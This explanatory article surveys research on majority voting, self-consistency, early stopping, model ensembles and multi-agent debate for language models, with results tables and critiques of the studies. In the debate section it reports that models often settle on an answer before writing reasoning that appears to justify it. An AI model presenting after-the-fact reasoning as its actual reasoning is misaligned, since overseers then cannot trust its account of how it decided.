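The accuracy of a vote depends on how often the correct answer's share of the vote falls below one half. The effective number of votes describes only how widely that share varies, so putting it into the jury theorem does not give the accuracy. The table compares three hypothetical models on questions with two options, all with an average accuracy of 70%. Models X and Y also have the same error correlation, 0.107, and therefore the same effective number of votes.

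| Model | One answer | 9 votes | 101 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every question | 70% | 90% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| X: 55% chance on half of the questions, 85% on the other half | 70% | 81% | 92% | 100% |
| Y: 40% chance on a fifth of the questions, 77.5% on the rest | 70% | 83% | 80% | 80% |

Model X is better than chance on every question, so correlation only slows the vote down. Model Y is worse than chance on a fifth of the questions, and voting eventually loses all of those. Aksu proves the general rule. If *q* is never exactly one half, then as *N* grows,

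$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\left(q < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This floor on the error applies to any shared cause of error, such as a misconception, a misleading document or the order of the options. In Byerly and Khashabi's experiments, one such cause was the placement of the key document at the end of a long prompt. With more than two options, the floor is the share of questions on which some wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

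Political theorists have found the same problem among human voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. A language model may not meet even this theorem's conditions, since model Y does worse with 101 votes than with nine.

### How often high agreement is wrong

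*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, from July 2026, measured how far agreement can be trusted. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions. The table shows the GPQA results, where "high agreement" means at least 80% of the 50 samples gave the same letter.

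| Model and prompt | Vote right | Questions with high agreement | Vote wrong despite high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often but were no more accurate than the mid-sized model's. Still, based on the figures in the table, its vote was right on 52% of the high-agreement questions and about 35% of the others. Agreement predicted a right vote better on AIME, where the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, than on GPQA, where it ranged from 0.20 to 0.38. This is probably again because wrong answers can scatter more widely on AIME.

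On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got strong agreement on a wrong answer, even though the students had written their own prompts. Some of these errors may be faults in the test, because a minority of the questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key.

The figure of 48% needs caution because the students did not record which version of each model they used. A smaller repetition with known versions and 48 questions gave similar results. Average agreement was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, and both votes were right on 48% of the questions. A more important limit is that the students did not ask GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, so its agreement mostly reflects the probability of its most likely answer letter. The result for GPT-4.1 mini suggests that a chain of thought would lower the figure. This part of the study did not include models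 with a built-in reasoning mode.

A further test varied the order of the options on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, with 50 samples in the original order and 50 in each of two random orders. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's vote fell from 0.50 to 0.29, and GPT-4.1's fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The most frequent answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose "D" about 15% of the time, regardless of the option's text.

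The study concludes that a meaningful share of the agreement comes from position. The changes in content support this, though rerunning the test in the original order would have shown how many of them were due to chance. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The smaller model's 95% intervals, 0.35 to 0.65 and 0.19 to 0.41, overlap. A preference for certain positions also should not lower average accuracy here, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle. Much of the drop must therefore come from either chance or some other effect of the new orders.

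### Votes that lower accuracy on most questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, first released in August 2026) compares the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each GPQA Diamond question. It covers two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with at least 64 samples per question.

| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, 64 votes |
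|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on most questions but raised the average slightly, because the gains were larger than the losses. If the right answer has a probability of 20% and loses the vote, that chance falls by at most 20 points. If it has a probability of 40% and wins, the chance rises by up to 60 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while the largest gains were 66 and 70.

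The high percentages of harmed questions mostly reflect how hard the test was for these models. Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing. After 64 votes, the answer to most questions is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a question in the second group counts as harmed if single samples sometimes got it right. The Qwen vote was wrong 63% of the time, so the share of questions it harmed could hardly have been much lower than 57%.

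The results suggest that it is hard to tell in advance which questions to vote on. Qwen would have scored 48.6% if someone who knew the answers had picked the best number of votes for each question. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most frequent answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. It scored 36.8%, practically the same as always voting. When at least 75% of all of Llama's samples agreed, the answer was right on only 28.6% of the questions, slightly less often than when agreement was below 50%. Only 35 questions reached 75% agreement, so the difference may be due to chance, but agreement was clearly of little use for this model.

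### Reasoning mode with the same weights

Models with a reasoning mode usually also differ in training and size from those without one, so it is hard to isolate how reasoning affects errors. In September 2026, Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the model's weights (its trained parameters). Each model answered 1,171 problems from five tests, eight times in each mode.

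The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *n<sub>a</sub>* of them give the wrong answer *a*, this chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if three of four wrong samples give 12 and the fourth gives 15, *C* is 0.5. A high *C* is bad for voting because the wrong votes tend to go to the same answer.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
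|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences are within the margin of error on their own, and the comparisons are not independent because they come from only two models, but the pattern is consistent. Since reasoning also reduces errors, the two modes fail on different sets of problems, which could distort the averages. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough problems left, and reasoning raised the figure in all nine.

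When most samples are wrong, a vote is less likely to recover the right answer with reasoning than without it, but the same experiment found that such cases were also less common with reasoning. Fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 13.6% of problems with reasoning, compared with 36.9% without it. The distribution of wrong answers matters mainly in these cases, because otherwise the right answer wins anyway.

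These effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, replacing one sample with a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for the reasoning models in the study and for the others. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they made far fewer errors to begin with.

### What remains for strong models

Strong models may have little left to gain from voting on the law school admission test (LSAT). Besides GPT-5, discussed earlier, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tested seven other reasoning models on the same 1,037 questions, voting over five samples from each. The table also includes each model's score from a separate run with one answer per question.

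| Model | First of five samples | Vote over five | Separate single run | All five samples the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 98.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 88.9% |
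| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 63.2% | 44.6% |

Compared with the first sample, voting added less than two points for each of the six large models and 3.9 and 4.9 points for the two small ones. Voting also replaced many of the small models' right answers with wrong ones. For the 7B model, it corrected 98 wrong answers and replaced 58 right ones.

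The study attributes the small gains of the large models to errors that usually recur in all five samples. That cannot fully explain GPT-5's result, since voting corrected nearly two thirds of its wrong first answers. However, GPT-5 scored 98.8% in the separate run, nearly as high as with voting. Its first sample may have been unusually poor, in which case the comparison overstates how much voting normally helps it.

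### Weighting votes by confidence

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples that look more reliable, using signals such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words like "maybe". Each was tried with eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode as one) on five tests, making 280 combinations. After correction for the number of comparisons, none beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. Before correction, five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

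Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that weighting by probability gave no benefit, and this result extends their finding to reasoning models and a wider range of signals. It does not cover methods that discard weak samples before the vote.

Bahuguna offers a partial explanation, based on a second set of samples from Qwen2.5-7B. For samples that disagreed with the most frequent answer to their question, the typical odds in favour of the letter they gave were at least 780 million to one. The chain of thought has apparently determined the answer by the time the model writes it, as firmly when the reasoning is wrong as when it is right. Over the whole test, right answers had slightly more extreme odds than wrong ones, but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong answers to the same question, which are what a vote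 has to choose between.

### Different models voting together

If one model repeats its own errors, asking several different models seems natural. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. Each model answered once, at temperature 0 and without internet access.

| | Accuracy |
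|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Questions on which at least one model was right | 98.4% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together. Saying that it does not help is too strong, since the vote was about 10 points better than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. A user without an answer key might not have known to trust Gemini 3.1 Pro, so voting would have been a reasonable choice. Someone who can test the models first would do better to use the best one.

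The second half is well supported. If 15 voters were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right on at least 98% of the questions. Three such voters would reach 84.4%, about the same as the 15 models did. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, because a single wrong answer would count as 100% agreement.

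If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the study's view that the group "knows" nearly every answer and that voting fails to bring this knowledge out.

Two further comparisons suggest that shared errors between models are common. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and picked the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as their preferences for certain letters would produce. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 picked the same wrong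 option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

*Too Consistent to Detect* found that stable errors on questions with free-text answers often differ between models. Part of the contrast with multiple-choice tests comes from the format. When two models both answer a four-option question wrong, they have only three wrong options to choose from and will often pick the same one by chance.

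### Different prompts for the same model

An easier way to seek variety is to give one model several sets of instructions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems within five hours on one graphics processor. The system voted over up to eight attempts by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The standard version used the same prompt for every attempt, while the mixed versions included prompts to try small cases first, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it.

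| Attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight with the standard prompt | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, three others | 40 |
| Three standard, five others | 40 |
| Two of each of the four prompts | 38 |
| Eight with the smaller gpt-oss-20b | 31.0 (average of 3 runs) |

These scores don't really support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety makes the vote worse, because the standard version's score ranged from 34 to 42 across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The mixed prompts made no visible difference, whereas a smaller model solved eight fewer problems.

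The paper's explanation is that the attempts were already uncorrelated, so different prompts could not reduce the correlation further. It estimates the correlation separately for each problem from the number of right votes *v* out of *N*, with *p̂* = *v*/*N*:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\frac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat{p}^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$$

All 19 estimates are negative because the formula allows no other result. With *v*/*N* in place of *p̂*, it reduces to −1/(*N* − 1), whatever the votes were. This gives −0.5 for three votes and −0.143 for eight, the same values as in the paper. The estimates therefore provide no evidence about correlation. Measuring it requires comparing results across problems, since a shared weakness causes nearly every attempt to fail on some of them.

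A simpler explanation for the result is that all four prompts rely on the same model. An instruction to work backwards may change how the model reaches an answer, but it does not add knowledge. When Nitarach used each alternative prompt for all eight attempts, each averaged between 36 and 39, below the standard prompt. Mixing them in may therefore have replaced better votes with weaker ones.

A better way of choosing among the attempts could still have improved the result. According to the organisers' analysis, gpt-oss-120b got about 45.5 of the 50 problems right at least once in 20 attempts. Unlike the 98.4% in the law test, this figure is unlikely to come from lucky guesses, because the problems are not multiple choice. A program that could check solutions might recover some of the right answers that lose the vote.

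### Weighting the models

A plain vote counts the weakest model as much as the strongest. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, work out what the weights should be. If the models make independent errors once the right answer is fixed, and the options appear in random order, the best possible rule gives model *i* the weight

$$w_i = \ln \frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

where *K* is the number of options and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's accuracy. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets a weight of zero, one with 60% accuracy gets 1.50, and one with 90% gets 3.30. If the strong model disagrees with two weak ones that give the same answer, the strong one wins by 3.30 to 3.01, whereas a plain vote would follow the weak ones. When all the models are equally accurate, the rule turns back into a plain vote.

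The accuracies are usually unknown, because finding them requires an answer key. Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often the models agree with one another over many questions. Roughly speaking, a model that often agrees with the others is probably accurate, because one that guesses would agree with them only by chance. They tested the method on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

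| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| UltraFeedback (which of two responses is better) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ARMMAN (which mothers will drop out of a health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat the plain vote on all three tasks and the best single model on two of them. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the plain vote. Weighting can therefore recover some correct answers that a plain vote loses when models share an error, but the weighted vote still got about three quarters of these questions wrong.

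The method does not fully solve the problem of shared errors. Although it uses correlations between answers, its main proofs assume that errors are independent given the right answer, and an appendix extends the theory to cases where they are not. Two models with the same misconceptions agree more often, so a method that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will tend to overrate both and count their shared mistakes twice. This may partly explain why the weighted vote's accuracy on MMLU fell to about 88.6% when Ai and colleagues added a weaker relative of each of the four models. With correct weights and independent errors, extra voters should not have lowered it.

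The theory also assumes that the order of the options does not affect the answers. Most of the stronger models in the study came close to meeting this assumption on ARMMAN. GPT-4o, for example, chose option A 49.7% of the time, while GPT-3.5-turbo chose it 76% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 21%. Weighting still beat plain voting in nearly all of the 16 groups of models tested on each task, including groups with biased members.

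Combining different models helps most when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. In a simulation by Ai and colleagues, four voters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% made independent errors on four-option questions. The plain vote was right 92.6% of the time and the weighted vote 94.9%, so both beat the best voter. With real models, the weighted vote was only about half a point ahead of the best single model on UltraFeedback and ARMMAN, even though GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B were almost equally accurate on both tasks. In the Colombian law test, accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so many weaker models could outvote the best one in a plain vote. Manrique and colleagues did not test a weighted vote or a smaller group of the strongest models, either of which might have come closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy.

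## How many rounds to run, and rounds in which voters see each other's answers

The simplest plan is to fix the number of samples in advance, say 40 for every question. All the samples can then run at once, but easy questions get as many as hard ones. If the first 21 samples agree, the other 19 cannot change the result, so a program that draws samples a few at a time could stop there.

### Stopping once a lead is secure

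Most stopping rules stop sooner, at a small risk that more samples would have changed the leading answer. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, uses the agreement among the samples so far to estimate how likely the leading answer is to stay ahead, and stops sampling when that probability is high enough.

Repeated checking has a catch, because a lead that arose by chance will look convincing at some point if a program checks often enough. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, designed a rule whose error limit holds however often the program checks. The user names the answer to test, *r*, before sampling begins. The program then keeps track of an imaginary bet that starts at 1. It multiplies the stake by 1 + λ whenever *r* gets a vote and by 1 − λ whenever the closest rival *a* gets one, for some λ between zero and one:

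$$E = (1+\lambda)^{N_r}(1-\lambda)^{N_a}$$

If *r* is no more probable than a given rival, the bet against that rival has no expected gain, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 60 is at most one in 60. For a total error limit of 5%, CITE requires the stake, averaged over several values of λ, to be at least 60. It also requires evidence that *r* is more probable than any unseen answer. After 12 samples, for instance, the rule still allows for an unseen answer with a probability of about 35%.

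The number of samples needed depends mainly on how far *r* leads, and hardly at all on how many answers are possible. On questions about emergency-room patients, CITE confirmed the open model Qwen3-30B's most frequent answer in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation where the answers were more spread out, it needed about 234 samples.

Ota and colleagues stress that their guarantee concerns the model's most frequent answer, which may not be correct. Voting would stop early on the goldfish misconception from the earlier example, which 90% of the samples gave. Reasoning mode may make such early stops more common. On problems with open-ended answers, Althoubi found that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. When votes are split among fewer answers, the leading answer pulls ahead faster, whether or not it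 is correct.

*Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) points out that early stopping also takes longer per question than running all the samples at once, because each batch has to wait for the one before. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) notes that stopping after two samples instead of five cuts the cost by a factor of 2.5 at most, whereas not voting saves the whole cost of the vote. Very small votes may not be worth running. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three samples roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA.

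### Winning by *k* votes

A simpler rule keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. With two possible answers, its accuracy follows from a short argument. Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, and the right answer wins by *w* + *k* votes to *w*. The mirror image of that sequence, with every right vote swapped for a wrong one, makes the wrong answer win. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as probable as the second, whatever *w* is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and its probability is

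$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The expected number of votes is *k*(2*P* − 1)/(2*p* − 1). The table gives both figures.

| Required lead | Each sample right 90% of the time | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8%, 2.4 votes | 69%, 3.8 votes | 31%, 3.8 votes |
| 4 | 99.98%, 5 votes | 84%, 13 votes | 16%, 13 votes |
| 8 | nearly 100%, 10 votes | 96%, 37 votes | 4%, 37 votes |

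For *p* = 60%, stopping at a lead of four reaches 84% accuracy with about 13 samples, while a vote of fixed size needs 23. The rule also uses few samples on easy questions, without anyone having to identify them. It doesn't help with questions the model usually gets wrong, as the last column shows.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of getting them all right.

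The researchers gave every move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The program accepted a move once it led by three votes. It discarded badly formatted responses and capped all responses at 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to about 10% in longer ones. The system made every move correctly.

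The formula shows why a lead of three votes was enough. If each sample is correct 99.9% of the time, a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, and the whole run succeeds with a probability of about 99.9%. With a two-vote lead, that probability would be about 35%.

It also matters that each vote covered a single move. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same accuracy per move, only about one response in 22,000 would be entirely right, and the program would wait a very long time for two matching ones. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote. With one step per vote, it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

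The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In a trial run twice on 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. But in the full run a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had given a wrong answer more often than the right one on even a single move, the solution would have failed.

Few tasks can be divided this neatly, because someone has to know the steps beforehand, each step must be solvable from a short description of the current state, and the right answer must be the most probable one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising it, and their prompt supplied the plan. Copying figures between forms or checking a contract clause by clause might qualify. Finding a proof or working out why a company is losing money probably doesn't, because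 most of the difficulty is in deciding what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues also report promising early results from a version that votes on how to split a task, but only for multiplying large numbers.

### Several cheap votes or one call in reasoning mode

Meyerson and colleagues estimated that solving the puzzle by voting would cost less with gpt-4.1-mini than with any other commercial model they considered. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move but cost more overall. A still more expensive reasoning model would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if it never made a mistake and needed only one call per move.

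That result came about largely because the moves were easy. The number of votes that cost as much as one reasoning call depends on token prices and answer lengths. If a direct answer takes 300 tokens and a reasoned one takes 6,000 at the same price per token, one reasoning call costs about as much as 20 votes. Twenty votes are plenty when each is right 90% of the time, but when the model usually prefers a wrong answer, they only confirm it, whereas reasoning can change which answer is most probable. Althoubi found far fewer problems where most samples were wrong when reasoning was on, so the reasoning call is probably the better choice for such problems, although no experiment described here compares the two at equal cost.

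### A debate, round by round

Interactive rounds put earlier answers into the prompt. In the simplest kind, a model reviews its own work. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. In one setting, having the model criticise and rewrite its answer scored 72.0%, while taking a vote among independent samples scored 78.3% for the same number of tokens.

Debate extends the idea to several agents, which here means several copies of a model, each with its own prompt. Du and colleagues made it popular in 2023. A typical debate runs as follows:

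1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own answer and those of the others, including their reasoning, and gives a new answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. The most frequent answer in the last round wins.

Suppose three agents answer 18, 18 and 26. The third may find its mistake when it reads the other two solutions. But if 26 is correct, reading them may lead the third agent to switch to the wrong answer.

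Since a debate ends with a vote, a fair test has to compare it with a vote without discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) does this with five agents on seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds, everyone sees everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
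| Debate, five rounds, everyone sees everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate, two rounds, each agent sees only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate, two rounds, a central agent merges the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting alone scored higher than debate for both models, but most of its lead with Qwen comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without that set, both methods score about 73% with Qwen, while voting still leads by about 2.5 points with Llama. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored about 94% on grade-school mathematics with either method.

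### Why discussion alone may add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of belief. Each agent holds points for every possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the agent's points. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it.

Suppose each of five agents starts with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three agents will give the right answer and two the wrong one. Each agent then adds one point for every answer given, which brings its totals to nine and six, so the right answer's share is still 60%. In any single debate, that share rises to 73% if all five agents are right and falls to 47% if only one is. But the expected share stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale.

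The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it can see, which holds for identical copies that all see one another. It also gives every answer the same weight, however good the argument for it. But the main reason to hold a debate is that sound arguments should persuade more often than faulty ones, and this second assumption rules that out. So the theorem is best read as a baseline. Debate can raise expected correctness only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, or if agents bring in something new.

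Under the same assumptions, debate can undo the benefit of voting. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing the expected share of correct agents, the group is right only 60% of the time.

Other work examines cases where the assumptions fail. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth well. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), expected correctness rises if agents report higher confidence when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) aims for the same effect by training models to criticise answers better. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that real debates can depart from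 the neutral pattern, with larger gains where the agents' first answers left more room for improvement.

Choi and colleagues also tested rules that stopped agents from changing certain answers. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, the average accuracy of Qwen's two-round debate rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just short of the plain vote. Keeping every correct answer once it appeared raised the average to 82%, but that requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

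A more recent test supports the baseline. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with a control in which the copies reconsidered their answers equally often without seeing one another's. Debate beat a vote by about one percentage point for two small open models and by less for a third. However, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common with debate than in the control. The effective number of independent votes from three debating agents was close to one.

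Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that had read the others' responses but had not yet written any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, it already gave the new answer at that point in 65% of cases, compared with 22% without other agents' responses. Much of the reasoning in a debate may therefore come after the decision it appears to justify.

Debate also uses more tokens, because every prompt contains the earlier responses. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), a debate among four agents over three rounds used 2.1 times as many tokens as a vote over 12 samples, although both made 12 calls. Nearly all the extra tokens were input, which is usually cheaper than output.

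### Voting or talking until everyone agrees

A debate can also end when enough agents agree, without a formal vote. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents. Three agents with different expert roles, all based on Llama 3 8B, discussed each question. The table gives average scores and leaves out approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many answers as they like. Agents often voted for every answer, and 59% of debates under this rule ended without a decision.

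| Test | One model, step by step | Voting rules | Consensus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

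Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, where voting scored 13.2 points higher on average. That gain comes from only two of the three reasoning tests, since StrategyQA shows no difference. The MuSR result also looks odd. If all the questions were murder mysteries with two suspects, as in the original collection, guessing would score about 50%. The low scores would then suggest a problem with the form of the answers, and the voting rules would have done little better than chance. The advantage of consensus on the knowledge tests is small, and with three runs per rule some of it may be noise.

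Another experiment in the same study varied the number of agents and the number of rounds before the vote, each from one to ten, on StrategyQA. Accuracy tended to rise slightly with more agents and to fall slightly with more rounds. Both trends are weak, but they fit the results of Choi and colleagues.

### When a weaker model joins the debate

Identical copies of a model can add little to one another's answers, so debate should work better between different models. Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) tested this in *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*. In abstract screening, researchers reviewing the medical literature pick the relevant studies from thousands of abstracts. Three inexpensive models judged 66,622 documents from 28 reviews against each review's criteria, then were given one another's answers and could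 change their own. The table shows mean average precision, which is higher when relevant studies are nearer the top of the resulting ranking.

| Ranking by | Treatment reviews, before and after debate | Diagnostic reviews, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.395, 0.376 | 0.271, 0.271 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.389, 0.402 | 0.266, 0.276 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.290, 0.419 | 0.182, 0.286 |
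| Average of the three | 0.462, 0.456 | 0.341, 0.328 |

Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model, gained by far the most and overtook the other two. After the debate, its rankings were closer to theirs than to its own earlier ones. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the researchers scored the first answers with their reasoning and the revised answers without it.

Averaging the three models' original scores still gave better rankings than any one model after the debate. Averaging cost about $111 for all the reviews, compared with about $526 for the debates. Averaging after the debate was slightly worse than averaging before it, probably because the models had become more alike. Debate is therefore a reasonable way to improve a weak model's answers, but anyone who already has answers from all three models can get better rankings by averaging them.

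### Herding

Voters can influence one another without exchanging any arguments. In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents acted one after another, under three conditions:

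- In the independent condition, agents saw the titles in random order and no information about earlier choices.
- Under weak influence, they also saw how many recommendations each song had received, still in random order.
- Under strong influence, the most recommended songs stood at the top of the list as well.

For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one independent group of 1,440 agents and eight separate groups of 720 under each kind of influence. All groups started with no recommendations, so differences between groups of the same model show how much the results depended on chance.

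Every model's recommendations moved away from its independent choices, and different groups made different songs popular. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models. For Gemma 3 4B, later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the early choices and 0.118 with independent appeal. For GPT-5, the correlations were 0.889 and 0.815. Models with a reasoning mode were less susceptible to influence on average.

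In the original experiment with people, the songs' popularity moved back towards their independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no such consistent correction. The comparison is loose, because people listened to songs while the models read lyrics, and people could choose how many songs to try.

Herding also appeared when every agent saw the songs in a new random order, so it does not require position bias. Sorting the songs by popularity increased herding for 12 of the 13 models. The agents may have been responding to position, but the prompt also told them that the list was sorted by popularity, which may have drawn more attention to the counts.

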